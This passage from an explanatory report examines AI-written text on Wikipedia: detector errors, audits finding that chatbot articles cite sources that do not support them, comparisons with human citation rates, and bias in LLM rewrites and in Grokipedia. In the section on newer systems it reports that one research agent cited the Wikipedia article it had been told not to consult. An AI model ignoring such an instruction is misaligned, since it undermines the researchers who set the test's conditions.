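None of the Wikipedia figures in the table gives the AI-written share of all new text. That share would have to include paragraphs added to existing articles, which give a detector less text to work with and often mix human and AI writing.

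### Where Pangram goes wrong

Pangram has a very good record on old Wikipedia text. Wiki Education reports that researchers ran student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's launch through it without giving it the dates, and it classified all of them as human. Pangram donates its service to Wiki Education, and one of the researchers works there, but the test is sensible. As with ClueBot NG's trial, though, finding no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero.

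The Pangram detector was less accurate on text that isn't ordinary prose. In 2025 it wrongly flagged some students' bibliographies, which mix descriptions of sources with formatted citations, and outlines made up of headings, bullet points and fragments. Wiki Education turned off the alerts for those exercises and changed its software to send Pangram only the prose. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that, according to the documentation for Pangram 4.1, the tool isn't meant for reference sections or AI translations. Nearly every good Wikipedia article has a reference section, so anyone who pastes in a whole page is probably including text the tool isn't meant to check.

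Pangram can also correctly flag AI-written text that the student did not generate. Some students had copied an AI-written section from an existing article into a sandbox to improve it, and Pangram flagged the sandbox. Cases where students said they had only used Grammarly, a writing assistant, were harder to judge. In Wiki Education's experience, Grammarly's smallest corrections never triggered Pangram, but its more advanced writing features did.

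Testing AI detectors on old text can't reveal errors caused by later changes in how people write. According to the Reuters Institute, natural shifts in language and new models can both mislead detectors. If people pick up phrases from chatbots, a detector may wrongly flag more human writing from 2026 than from 2015.

### The volunteers' list of signs

Editors without a detector can consult Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, an advice page by WikiProject AI Cleanup that collects habits of chatbots, with examples from real edits. As of October 2026, it lists these as the most common in new text, apart from a few unambiguous giveaways:

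- Markdown, a formatting code that chatbots use and Wikipedia doesn't
- AI-written edit summaries
- disclaimers about which sources were available
- vague statements that one thing is connected with another
- stock phrases stressing that the media have covered the subject

Other signs concern tone. An article on Catalonia's statistics office described its founding as "marking a pivotal moment" in regional statistics. According to the page, LLMs favour statistically likely wording, so they replace unusual facts with generic praise. For example, they might call the inventor of a train-coupling device "a revolutionary titan of industry".

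No single sign proves that AI wrote a passage, because LLMs learned these habits from human writing, including Wikipedia. People wrote press releases and travel brochures in this style long before chatbots. The signs also go out of date. An older copy of Wikipedia's "Signs of AI writing" notes that newer models tend to be more subtly positive than GPT-4 was. The Decoder reports that the guide recommends looking for a combination of signs. A person might well call a town "vibrant", but is much less likely to do so in Markdown, with a chatbot's edit summary and a disclaimer about missing sources.

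In one 2025 study that the page cites, expert annotators recognized 90% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 3.3% of human ones, while people who rarely used LLMs did only slightly better than chance. The share of an expert's tags that are wrong also depends on how common AI text is. At those rates, about 41% of the tags would be wrong if 5% of pages were AI-generated, and about 13% if 20% were. The older copy of the page mistakenly concluded from the 90% figure alone that an expert who tags ten pages has probably made one mistake. The October 2026 text no longer makes this claim.

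According to the page, editors also should not treat the signs as the problem to fix. Someone who deletes "pivotal" and the stray formatting may leave an unsupported claim that the next editor will find harder to notice.

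## Is AI-written text less accurate than what people write?

In the fullest check so far, Wiki Education staff spent a month of 2025 comparing 178 articles that had been flagged as AI-written with their sources. More than two-thirds of the articles failed. This is good evidence against pasting a chatbot's answer into Wikipedia, but weaker evidence about AI writing in general, because citations in human-written articles also fail surprisingly often, and at least one program that searches the literature before writing has done better than Wikipedia's editors. Nearly all of this research measures whether a source supports a claim, and much less of it measures whether the claim is true.

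### The audit of 178 articles

Wiki Education had spot-checked newcomers' citations since ChatGPT's release, mainly to check that the sources existed. In the first half of 2025, two of its staff, Brianda Felix and Ian Ramjohn, saw more and more text with bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. They cared more about whether the facts were right than about the formatting, which other editors routinely fix. Sage Ross, the organization's chief technology officer, therefore ran all 3,078 new articles from its programs since 2022 through the AI detector Pangram, which flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month that summer reviewing those articles.

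Wiki Education's staff expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles (about 12) had any. The rest cited real, relevant publications. But more than two-thirds of the articles failed verification, meaning that the cited source existed but did not contain the information. Wiki Education reports that in most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. Most of the edits that its staff reverted had "seemed acceptable with a cursory review".

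Wiki Education's staff moved recent articles back to sandboxes, cut others down to stubs if the topic was notable, and proposed some for deletion. Other editors cancelled several of the deletion proposals, even though the staff believed the content was entirely made up. The repairs probably took far more time than the participants had spent writing.

Wiki Education's staff could not tell which of the failed claims were true, so their audit measured whether sources supported the claims rather than whether the claims were accurate. Unsupported claims are still a serious problem on Wikipedia, because an editor who wants to keep one has to start the research again.

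### How a real source ends up under the wrong sentence

A person who writes from sources usually reads a page, writes a sentence and then cites the page, so the citation records where the sentence came from. A chatbot without a search tool generates both the sentence and the citation from patterns in what texts on the topic tend to say and cite. The sentence may be right and the cited work may be well known, but the sentence wasn't drawn from that work, so the work may not support it.

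Searching the web first reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an experiment in which van Dort and Heuss looked inside a model that retrieves documents before it answers. They found that the model can cite a passage for a statement it didn't take from that passage, so a citation doesn't prove that the model used the source. The paper also cites Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that about 30% of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support in the sources it cited. Models seem to be better at reading a document than at citing one. When Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo answer eight questions about journal articles, 86 to 98% of its answers were correct.

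WikiProject AI Cleanup's example of the problem is an article on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, to which somebody had added AI-written paragraphs citing German and French works. Both works exist, but 林 reports that they are off topic and that the French one is about a different organism. Xataka On's *Wikipedia Is Filling Up So Much With AI-Generated Content* adds that neither work mentions the beetle and that the project's volunteers edited the article.

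A patroller who only checked that the two references were real would have let the paragraphs through. Anyone who opened the references and could read a little French or German would have quickly seen the mismatch. The typical article in Wiki Education's audit is harder to catch because its sources are about the right subject, so an editor has to read a whole source to be sure that it doesn't contain the claim.

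Invented sources are easier to deal with. Xataka On also describes volunteers deleting an AI-written article on Leninist historiography that cited nonexistent Russian and Hungarian works. Chatbots still produce such references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3 to 13% of cited web addresses are fabricated. That range can't be compared directly with Wiki Education's 7%, which is the share of articles with at least one fake source.

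### What the audit left out

Wiki Education did not compare the flagged articles with human-written ones. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, responded to Wiki Education's post by objecting that mismatched citations had always been rampant on Wikipedia, and asked for the baseline rate. Wiki Education could have estimated one, because its participants had also written 2,900 articles that Pangram did not flag. Staff could have reviewed 178 of those from the same terms alongside the flagged articles, without knowing which were which. That would have provided a control group and blinded the reviewers. The staff knew that Pangram had flagged every article they read, which may have made them stricter about borderline cases.

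Another Hacker News reader wondered whether many more of the articles were AI-written, with only the worst bad enough to detect. Pangram analyzes wording without checking the sources, so it can't select for bad citations directly. It might do so indirectly, because a student who rewrites a chatbot's draft with the source open produces text that is harder to detect and probably better supported. The audit is therefore most informative about chatbot text that people pasted with little change. It also covers only people in Wiki Education's programs, mostly students, using models from 2025 or earlier.

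The lack of a control group matters more for some results than for others. Suppose 27% of the cited claims in ordinary human-written articles lack support, which is close to what researchers have measured. If the errors were independent, an article with ten cited claims would have a 96% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. Wiki Education doesn't say in its post how many bad claims an article needed to count as failing. If one was enough, a failure rate of more than two-thirds is not obviously worse than the rate for articles people write unaided.

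This can't explain the articles in which nearly every cited sentence failed. If each claim independently had the same 27% chance of failing, the chance that at least nine out of ten fail would be below one in 10,000. Errors aren't independent, because a careless writer tends to be careless throughout. Some human-written articles will therefore be that bad, but it is hard to believe that most are.

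The same statement implies a rough failure rate for sentences. If "most" articles means at least half, "nearly every" sentence means at least 90%, and the articles had similar numbers of cited sentences, then at least 45% of those sentences failed. The true figure could be much higher.

### How often do people's citations fail?

Earlier research on Wikipedia's references often did not test whether the sources agreed with the articles. For example, Dartmouth (2016) describes a study of 295,800 citations in 5,000 English articles that instead examined whether each citation gave readers a practical way to check the source.

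*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci et al., 2025) tested whether cited sources support the claims in 1,485 Wikipedia biographies. An LLM, GPT-4o-mini, broke each sentence into small claims, which gave nearly 100,000 claims with citations to freely accessible web sources. The model then picked out up to three sentences from the sources as evidence and scored each claim from −1 (refuted) to 1 (fully supported). Of the cited claims in the body of the articles, 26.5% scored zero or below, which the study counted as unsupported. The figure was about 30% in the version published in July 2026 (Walden, Ricci et al., 2026).

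These numbers are less reliable than they look. In a pilot on 160 claims, the human annotators agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so the task is evidently difficult. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, which made it a reasonable substitute for a human annotator. Some claims are also wrongly flagged as unsupported because of how Wikipedia editors place citations. An editor may put several references at the end of a paragraph, or a single one at the start, so the reference that supports a claim may be attached to a different sentence.

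Other choices may have made human-written text look better supported than it is. Walden and colleagues picked biographies because they contain many simple, uncontroversial facts, such as dates and places. They left out sentences without citations, and suspect that support would have been lower if they had included every sentence that needed a citation. Their results don't cover printed books and paywalled papers, which they could not check on this scale.

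A much smaller study, *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024), reached nearly the same number by having human experts grade statements from Wikipedia articles on human genes. Of 146 statements with citations, 42 (28.8%) lacked support in the cited source. For 16 of these, the researchers judged that another source in the article probably supported the statement, or that the citation was too broad, for example a link to a whole database. The other 26 were more serious because they contradicted their sources, went well beyond them or had no support in any of them.

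Between a quarter and a third of cited claims on Wikipedia may fail a strict check, at least in biographies and gene articles. The articles the audit flagged were probably much worse, though nobody knows by how much. Wikipedia's failures also tend to be scattered among sound claims, so one reader can fix them one at a time, whereas an article with almost no supported sentences has to be rewritten.

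### How often is Wikipedia simply wrong?

An unsupported statement can still be true, and researchers have found lower rates of error than of unsupported statements. The Signpost (2025) covered a study in which researchers used a program called CLAIRE to look for statements that contradict something else in Wikipedia. They estimated that about 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts do, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. The program misses some contradictions, and it can't detect an error that nothing else in the encyclopedia contradicts.

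Error rates look higher when counted by page, because a single mistake is enough to count a long article as flawed. heise's *Wikipedia criticized for many errors and outdated information* describes an investigation in which reporters screened a random sample of pages with AI, archivists checked the results, and two human reviewers had to be convinced of each error. More than a third of the pages had a problem. At least 20% contained outdated information, and almost as many contained something that had never been correct. No comparable investigation of AI-written Wikipedia articles exists, which is one reason the argument has been mostly about citations.

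### Programs that search before they write

Pasting in a chatbot's answer is about the least careful way to use an LLM. In 2024, two research groups published systems that find sources and then write from them.

*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called STORM, which derives several perspectives on a topic from the tables of contents of Wikipedia articles on related topics. An event planner and a casual reader, for example, would want to know different things about an Olympic opening ceremony. For each perspective, one LLM plays a Wikipedia writer who asks questions, and another plays an expert who answers them from web searches. A filter removes sources that are unreliable under Wikipedia's guideline. STORM then makes an outline and writes each section from the collected documents.

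An LLM judged that the citations supported about 85% of STORM's sentences. Most of the others contained improper inferences or inaccurate paraphrases rather than invented facts. Ten experienced Wikipedia editors gave STORM's articles on 20 topics an average of only 3.8 out of 7 for verifiability, no better than a simpler system that also searched for sources. The editors didn't agree closely with each other, so the exact score means little, but their comments explain the low marks. The articles tended to connect facts that their sources did not, which Wikipedia's no original research policy forbids.

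The editors also found the articles less informative than the real Wikipedia pages. Still, all ten agreed that STORM would help them prepare to write, and eight thought it would help with an article on a new topic. They saw it as a research aid whose drafts need rewriting.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from WikiCrow, a system that writes articles about genes. Skarlinski and colleagues, most of them at the research organization FutureHouse, built it on PaperQA2, a program that searches scientific papers. PaperQA2 can revise its search terms based on the results and follow citations between papers. A language model summarizes each promising passage and scores its relevance to the question, and only the highest-scoring summaries go into the final answer. WikiCrow asks PaperQA2 about a gene's structure, function, interactions and medical significance, then combines the answers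 into an article. Each article took about eight minutes and cost $4.48.

The researchers used WikiCrow to generate 240 articles on genes that already had a Wikipedia article longer than a stub. They gave experts a shuffled sample of statements from both sets without saying where each came from. Of the WikiCrow statements, 13.5% had a citation that did not support them, compared with 24.9% for Wikipedia. WikiCrow left 3.5% of its statements uncited, compared with 13.6% for Wikipedia. Among only the statements with citations, 13.9% of WikiCrow's were unsupported, about half of Wikipedia's 28.8%. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with fewer than 200 statements from each source.

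This study measured the same kind of failure as Wiki Education's audit, but with a matched control group and blind graders. It shows that AI-written text can have better citations than the human-written text it would replace. But it is less clear how far this result extends. FutureHouse was testing its own product. Gene articles also suit a program like this because they follow a standard plan and draw on research papers, whereas the only sources on a village or a minor politician might be a few local newspaper stories. The experts graded single statements, so the test might not reveal a poor choice of facts or a misleading connection between two sentences. Skarlinski and colleagues expected GPT-4 to make many errors if someone simply asked it for a Wikipedia article.

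FutureHouse reported that about 9% of the statements written by an earlier version of WikiCrow were incorrect. The difference from the later result doesn't mean the program got worse, because the earlier test grouped irrelevant citations with missing ones in a separate category, while the later test counted statements with irrelevant citations as unsupported.

### Tests of newer systems

Commercial "deep research" agents, which search the web in many steps and return a report with citations, now offer ordinary users something similar. *Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the writing of these agents with 100 Good Articles, which are Wikipedia articles that have passed a volunteer review against set criteria. All 100 were new in 2025, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. In December 2025, the researchers had each agent write on the same topics.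 A smaller model then extracted the agents' statements and checked them against the web pages the agents cited.

The best system, an open-source agent running on GPT-5, cited a page that supported its statement 67.6% of the time. The figure was 67.0% for Google's agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, 57% for OpenAI's o3 agent and 28% for Perplexity's agent. Wang and colleagues treat these scores as a supplementary measure because agents also lost marks for leaving statements without a citation and for citing pages that the checker couldn't open.

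Outright contradictions of the agent's own source were much rarer, at 3 to 7% of statements. In most failures, then, the source probably didn't address the statement or the checker couldn't read the source. Contradictions of the Wikipedia article are closer to a measure of accuracy, assuming the article is right. Gemini 3 Pro's agent had the lowest rate, at 7.6%, but reading Wikipedia may have helped it. The researchers had told the agents not to do so, yet 23% of that agent's statements cited the article it was supposed to match. GPT-5's agent almost never cited the article, and 10.5% of its statements conflicted with it.

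The agents also left out most of the facts in the Wikipedia articles. The best of them covered 31%, and on parasitic ants, all of them missed precise figures such as gene counts. They tended to do better on topics with more page views, probably because more has been written about those topics online. Wikipedia already covers most popular topics, so the agents may do worse on new articles.

Wang and colleagues did not publish a support score for the Good Articles themselves. *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* (2025) scores the citations of several article-writing programs but also leaves the row for human writers blank, because some of the links were inaccessible. The studies of human citations suggest that people don't score close to 100%, though a reader may assume they do when their score is missing.

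| Text | Who checked it | Cited claims without support |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies, Walden and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 26.5%, later about 30% |
| Wikipedia gene articles, Skarlinski and colleagues | Blinded experts | 28.8% |
| WikiCrow gene articles, Skarlinski and colleagues | Blinded experts | 13.9% |
| STORM articles, Shao and colleagues | Mistral 7B, a small LLM | About 15% of sentences |
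| Best agent of December 2025, Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32%, including unreadable pages |
| Flagged articles, Wiki Education | Staff who knew of the flags | At least 45%, a rough estimate |

Only the two rows for gene articles can be compared directly, because the same experts graded both. The other rows differ in topics, graders and definition of support, so a gap of a few points between them doesn't show that one kind of text is more accurate. The best agent faced a harsher test, on topics chosen for their complexity, which may explain why its 32% is slightly worse than the human figures.

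Reference counts are also a weak measure of accuracy. PsyPost's *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources* reports that Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, averages 20 references per thousand words, compared with Wikipedia's 35. Having fewer references probably leaves more claims without a source, but the count doesn't show whether the cited sources support the claims.

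### What Wiki Education's staff and instructors say now

The systems that Wang and colleagues tested are already a year old. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) offers more recent, though informal, evidence in its summary of a panel discussion held on 2 September. Sage Ross said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that linking a specific claim to a specific source "is where AI usually completely breaks ...".

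Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, reported that he could find some way, "without exception", in which his students' flagged text failed verification. He also noticed that chatbots tend to cite freely available websites over authoritative books and paywalled scholarship. A citation can therefore support its claim and still be a poor choice of source, and the percentages in the table don't measure this.

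Ross and Wunsch see far more of this text than most people do, and Ross has edited Wikipedia for many years. But a lot of human writing would also fail Wunsch's test. At the rates Walden and colleagues measured, a careful reader would find an unsupported claim in almost any article with ten citations. Both men were also talking about text that students hand in, often from whichever chatbot was available, rather than the best that a current research agent can produce.

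In July 2026, Wiki Education wrote that text flagged by Pangram has "a strong likelihood" of failing verification. It gave no failure rate for either flagged or unflagged text, so readers still lacked the baseline they had asked for in January. Its staff allow flagged text back in if the student can quote the passage that supports each claim, which at least makes the decision depend on the citations rather than on whether AI was used.

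### What a fair experiment would compare

A fair experiment would take topics that deserve a Wikipedia article but don't have one, and assign them at random to newcomers. Some would write from sources without AI, some would paste in a current chatbot's answer, and some would have the chatbot write a draft and then check every sentence. A research agent would write on the same topics without human help. This would separate the effect of the tool from that of the person, which wasn't possible in the audit because students who paste in chatbot text may be the ones who would have written careless articles anyway.

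Graders would need access to a good library so they could check books and paywalled papers. They would see all the articles in one format, without stray bold type that might reveal which ones a chatbot wrote. For each claim, they would record separately whether the cited source supports it and whether it is true. They would also need to note important omissions, because a writer can get a perfect score for support by saying very little.

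The sample would have to be larger than in the gene study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 27% and 35%, the graders would need to check about 520 claims for each method. That figure assumes the claims are independent, but errors cluster within articles, so the real number would be higher. English Wikipedia has banned most LLM-written text since March 2026, so the researchers would have to keep the articles off the live site.

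Researchers would also need to record how long each person worked. Wiki Education's staff believe that verifying an AI-generated article takes them far longer than researching and writing one themselves. If they are right, people who draft with a chatbot and check everything might produce articles as accurate as anyone else's, but finish fewer in the same time.

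## Does AI-assisted editing make articles less neutral?

An article whose citations all check out can still be slanted in its wording or in its selection of facts, views and sources. LLMs remove loaded wording fairly well, but they also make many unrelated changes. There is less evidence about what they leave out, and most of it comes from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that an LLM writes without volunteer editors. Nobody seems to have compared the neutrality of AI-assisted and unassisted Wikipedia articles on similar topics.

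### Can an LLM recognize a biased sentence?

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose LLMs can apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy to wording. They used before-and-after pairs of sentences from edits made between 2004 and 2019 for which the editor gave neutrality as the reason. In the first task, three models labeled single sentences, half from before an edit and half from after, as neutral or biased. Some prompts gave only a minimal definition of neutrality, some quoted Wikipedia's guidelines, and some also described the kinds of biased language in the dataset. The researchers tested each kind of prompt with and without ten examples of editors' decisions.

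The models averaged 58% accuracy at labeling sentences as biased or neutral, compared with 50% for guessing. The best combination of model and prompt reached about 64%. Neither the guidelines nor the examples reliably changed accuracy. Without examples, GPT-3.5 called too many sentences biased (83%), while Mistral-Medium called too many neutral.

The models did best when a sentence contained an obvious opinion word, such as "brilliant", but these words also caused errors. For example, GPT-4 flagged judgmental language in a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. The sentence attributed the insult to the advertisement, which is how editors should handle opinions under the policy.

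On average, the models flagged 63% of the biased sentences and 47% of the neutral ones. If 5% of new sentences had biased wording and the models erred at the same rates, about 93% of their flags would be wrong. Ordinary sentences are probably easier to classify, since the neutral ones in this test were sentences an editor had just cleaned up.

The test was hard because the models didn't see the rest of the article and each "correct" answer was one editor's decision. In an older experiment, people asked to pick out the biased word in a sentence succeeded only 37% of the time. The models tested are also several generations old. Specialized tools can do better. According to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), models that researchers trained on editors' own neutrality decisions have generally performed well at judging tone.

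### Why readers prefer rewrites that editors might reject

In the second task, GPT-4 rewrote 200 sentences that editors had found biased, under four sets of instructions. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the words it removed with the words the editor had removed:

recall = words both removed ÷ words the editor removed

precision = words both removed ÷ words the model removed

If an editor cuts two words and GPT-4 cuts those two and four others, its recall is 100% and its precision is 33%. On average, GPT-4's recall was 79% and its precision 37%, so it cut most of the words editors cut, but also many they kept. It added or removed about 14 words per sentence, compared with about four for the editors. Editors mostly cut words, while GPT-4 added more than it cut. The most restrained instructions raised precision to 47% but lowered recall to 67%.

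The researchers then showed 147 crowdworkers in the United States pairs of rewrites, one by GPT-4 and one by an editor, without saying which was which. The crowdworkers chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent about 61% of the time.

One of the sentences shows how readers and editors can reasonably disagree. It began with "Unfortunately" and stated that people in Java seldom speak a certain language, "especially because they think out of date". The editor changed only "unfortunately", while one of GPT-4's versions also replaced the faulty final clause with "reflecting changes in linguistic preference". The new clause is smoother, but it leaves out that people think the language is out of date.

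Crowdworkers who see only the sentences are likely to prefer the smoother one, and developers train chatbots to produce text that people like. An editor also has to check whether every changed word still matches the cited source. Checking four changes is quick, but checking 14 may take longer than cutting "unfortunately" by hand. In a small check, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the models mostly added unnecessary words, not new facts, so the usual problem may be wasted time more than new errors.

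Some rewrites failed even on neutrality. An editor had removed the word "noted" before a photographer's name. One GPT-4 version also removed it, but added that he was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography". In other cases, GPT-4 did better than the editor. In a sentence about conditions that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat", the editor changed the phrase to "treats", which is more confident. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services" in another. Wikipedia advises editors to be careful with "claims", but both versions are arguably closer to its policy than the editor's.

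### Promoters and partisans

Some people use LLMs to write articles they never meant to be neutral. Brooks and colleagues read the 45 new articles from August 2024 that both their detectors flagged, and looked at what else the creators had done on Wikipedia. Eight of the articles promoted small businesses, restaurants, websites and the like. One linked to a winery video with fewer than 100 views. Another described a British estate and its supposedly notable former residents. The moderator who deleted it noted that the house was for sale, and that the only reference with a working link didn't mention the estate.

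Another eight articles took sides on political topics. One user wrote five of these, about contentious moments in Albanian history. The user had changed a conflict's outcome in an existing article from "Mixed Results" to "Victory", and an hour later created an AI-written article about an uprising in the same region. Wikipedia's volunteers have since deleted the flagged pages and banned the user for operating several accounts. Two other articles were nominally about subjects such as weapons or political movements but mostly discussed JD Vance or Volodymyr Zelensky.

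That makes 16 slanted articles out of 45, but Brooks and colleagues did not read a matching set of unflagged articles, and new human-written articles also include plenty of advertising. The Albanian editor was already slanting articles by hand, so the LLM probably increased their speed more than their motive. They created three AI-written articles in a single day. Other flagged articles, on subjects such as fungi and snakes, were well structured and had good citations. Their writers seemed to know the subject and to be using an LLM as a writing aid.

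Sage Ross of Wiki Education thinks AI tools have made it easier to promote a person, product or cause on Wikipedia. Imitating the site's neutral tone used to take effort, which deterred some promoters. AI removes that effort and, in his words, "lets you do things at a much higher scale". Obscure articles have become targets too, because chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly.

The rewriting experiment makes this plausible, since a model that strips most of the loaded words from a biased sentence can presumably do the same to a press release. Promotional wording prompts patrollers to check the sources and who wrote the page, so without it they have to find the conflict of interest some other way.

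The promotional articles from 2024 don't support Ross's claim very well, because moderators recognized several as "unambiguous advertising". However, researchers would also find well-disguised advertisements harder to recognize, so they may have counted mainly the clumsy ones. Ross was speaking from experience and gave no figures.

Research on edits to US politicians' pages suggests that subtle slant would last longer than obvious slant. In *Editorial governance under pressure*, Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026) examined editing during the 2024 election and labeled more than 1,700 edits by hand. Volunteers responded quickly to high-risk edits, but lower-risk problems could remain for long periods. Only about 1% of the labeled edits contained overt misinformation, and these more often involved biased language than false facts. The study wasn't about AI, but polished promotional text would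 be among the lower-risk problems that volunteers were slower to fix.

### How free sources can tilt an article

The art historian Oliver Wunsch noticed that chatbots favor free websites over books and paywalled research. This is a problem for neutrality as well as quality, because a writer who reads only free sources may misjudge how prominent each view is, and therefore how much space it should get.

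Suppose that, in their books about a famine, eight out of ten historians blame government policy and the other two blame the weather. If most of the free web pages about the famine come from that government's ministries, a chatbot may present the weather as the main cause. Every sentence could match its source and be neutral in tone, so a tone checker would find nothing to flag, and a patroller would have to know the books to notice the problem.

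Which way articles lean depends on who publishes for free. Companies publish free material about their products and campaign groups about their causes, while universities and serious newspapers often charge for theirs. Human editors also find free sources easier to use, so the problem predates chatbots. The important question is how much worse chatbots make it, and so far researchers have measured this kind of difference only in Grokipedia.

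### What Grokipedia's articles look like

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025. xAI's LLM, Grok, writes and revises the articles, and readers can only suggest changes. Musk had called Wikipedia "Wokepedia" and promised a less biased alternative.

Much of the first version of Grokipedia came from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of its 885,279 articles and found that 56% carried a notice crediting Wikipedia. Some of the others copied Wikipedia without credit. An article on an Indian power station reproduced Wikipedia's grammatical mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

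Grokipedia cites more right-leaning news outlets than Wikipedia mostly in the articles that Grok changed. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles on heavily edited topics and scored the news outlets cited in each from left to right. The scores barely differed where Grokipedia stayed close to Wikipedia, but where it diverged, it tended to cite outlets further to the right, especially on religion and history. Its sources still leaned left overall. Grok had rewritten 66% of the articles more extensively, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), which describes the published version of this research. The scores are based on American politics, and an outlet's general leaning is only a rough guide to any one story.

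Grokipedia and Wikipedia differ more clearly in the types of source they cite than in the politics of those sources. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) used an LLM to classify nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of articles. In history and society, scholarly works made up 14% of citations in the average Grokipedia article and 36% in the average Wikipedia article. In science and technology, companies' own publications accounted for 19% in Grokipedia and 11% in Wikipedia. Overall, user-generated content, such as social media posts, was nearly five times as common in Grokipedia. A preference for free sources would produce this pattern, but the study didn't test whether paywalls were the reason.

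Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. This seems to contradict Mehdizadeh and colleagues' finding, but the two studies used different methods, articles and versions of Grokipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis classified websites, so a scholarly book cited through Google Books didn't count as academic. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each cited work, which is the better way to find out how much scholarship an article uses.

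### How Grokipedia describes politicians

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four LLMs rate the Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,394 members of government from around the world, on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in favor. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral on average, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. Grokipedia was particularly favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and somewhat unfavorable to those from parties that support LGBT equality. Party ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

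*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) used a classifier to estimate, for each sentence in articles about 1,614 American politicians, whether the writer seemed to support conservatives or liberals. For example, Wikipedia reports plainly that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed an abortion ban in 2019. Grokipedia introduces the same fact with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier's estimate that the writer supports conservatives rises from almost 0 to almost 1.

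For the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos compared these estimates with voting records, which give each politician a score from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Grokipedia's apparent lean rose about twice as steeply with this score as Wikipedia's did. The difference between the two encyclopedias was roughly

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

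By this formula, Grokipedia moves strong conservatives to the right and strong liberals to the left, which is why Koch and Posztos describe it as stretching the spectrum rather than favoring a party. But the formula isn't symmetrical, because a politician at zero moves right by 0.067 and only those below about −0.3 move left. Republicans whose races received money from Musk's political action committee showed no clear extra shift.

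The classifier doesn't distinguish between sentences that take a side and sentences that describe someone who does. DeWine has long opposed abortion, so a human editor might keep the description but object to "pro-life", which is one side's preferred term. Longer articles could also simply describe more political positions, though the result held among the pairs closest in length.

| What researchers measured | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Source and date of the articles |
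|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to sites that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable" | 2.9% | 5.4% | Triedman and Mantzarlis, October 2025 |
| Articles citing at least one site on Wikipedia's blacklist | 0.6% | 5.5% | Triedman and Mantzarlis, October 2025 |
| LLM ratings that called a politician's biography biased | 29.7% | 39% | Vlahos and colleagues, March 2026 |
| Scholarly share of citations, history and society | 36% | 14% | Mehdizadeh and colleagues, September 2026 |
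| Rise in conservative lean per point of ideology score | 0.21 | 0.44 | Koch and Posztos, November 2026 |

The first two rows measure Grokipedia against Wikipedia's own standards, which Musk rejects. Triedman also does part-time contract work for Wikimedia Enterprise, though he did the research independently. But the two researchers got a similar result with reliability scores from outside Wikipedia.

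### Why Grokipedia is a poor guide to AI-assisted editing

If a volunteer used a chatbot to add "A longstanding pro-life advocate" to Wikipedia, anyone could remove the phrase and argue about it on the talk page, whereas Grokipedia's readers can only suggest changes. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages and found no decisions on readers' suggestions after late April 2026. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. The site's log also listed as rejected some corrections that Grok had earlier accepted, and in several cases the corrected text was still in the article. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, reports that updates resumed in late September.

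Community review probably makes articles more neutral. Koch and Posztos cite research that found less bias in Wikipedia articles with more revisions. This could be partly because popular topics attract both more editors and better sources, but the finding fits how Wikipedia is supposed to work.

Grokipedia also reflects choices made by its owner, xAI, which hasn't published its instructions to Grok. Yasseri and Mohammadi suspect that the rightward shift on contested topics was deliberate. A volunteer who uses another company's chatbot is using a different model with different instructions, and Koch and Posztos couldn't tell whether other LLMs would write these biographies the same way. Gildersleve (2025, *Grokipedia falls flat but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia*) also considers Grokipedia a poor comparison because it lacks many of Wikipedia's interactive functions.

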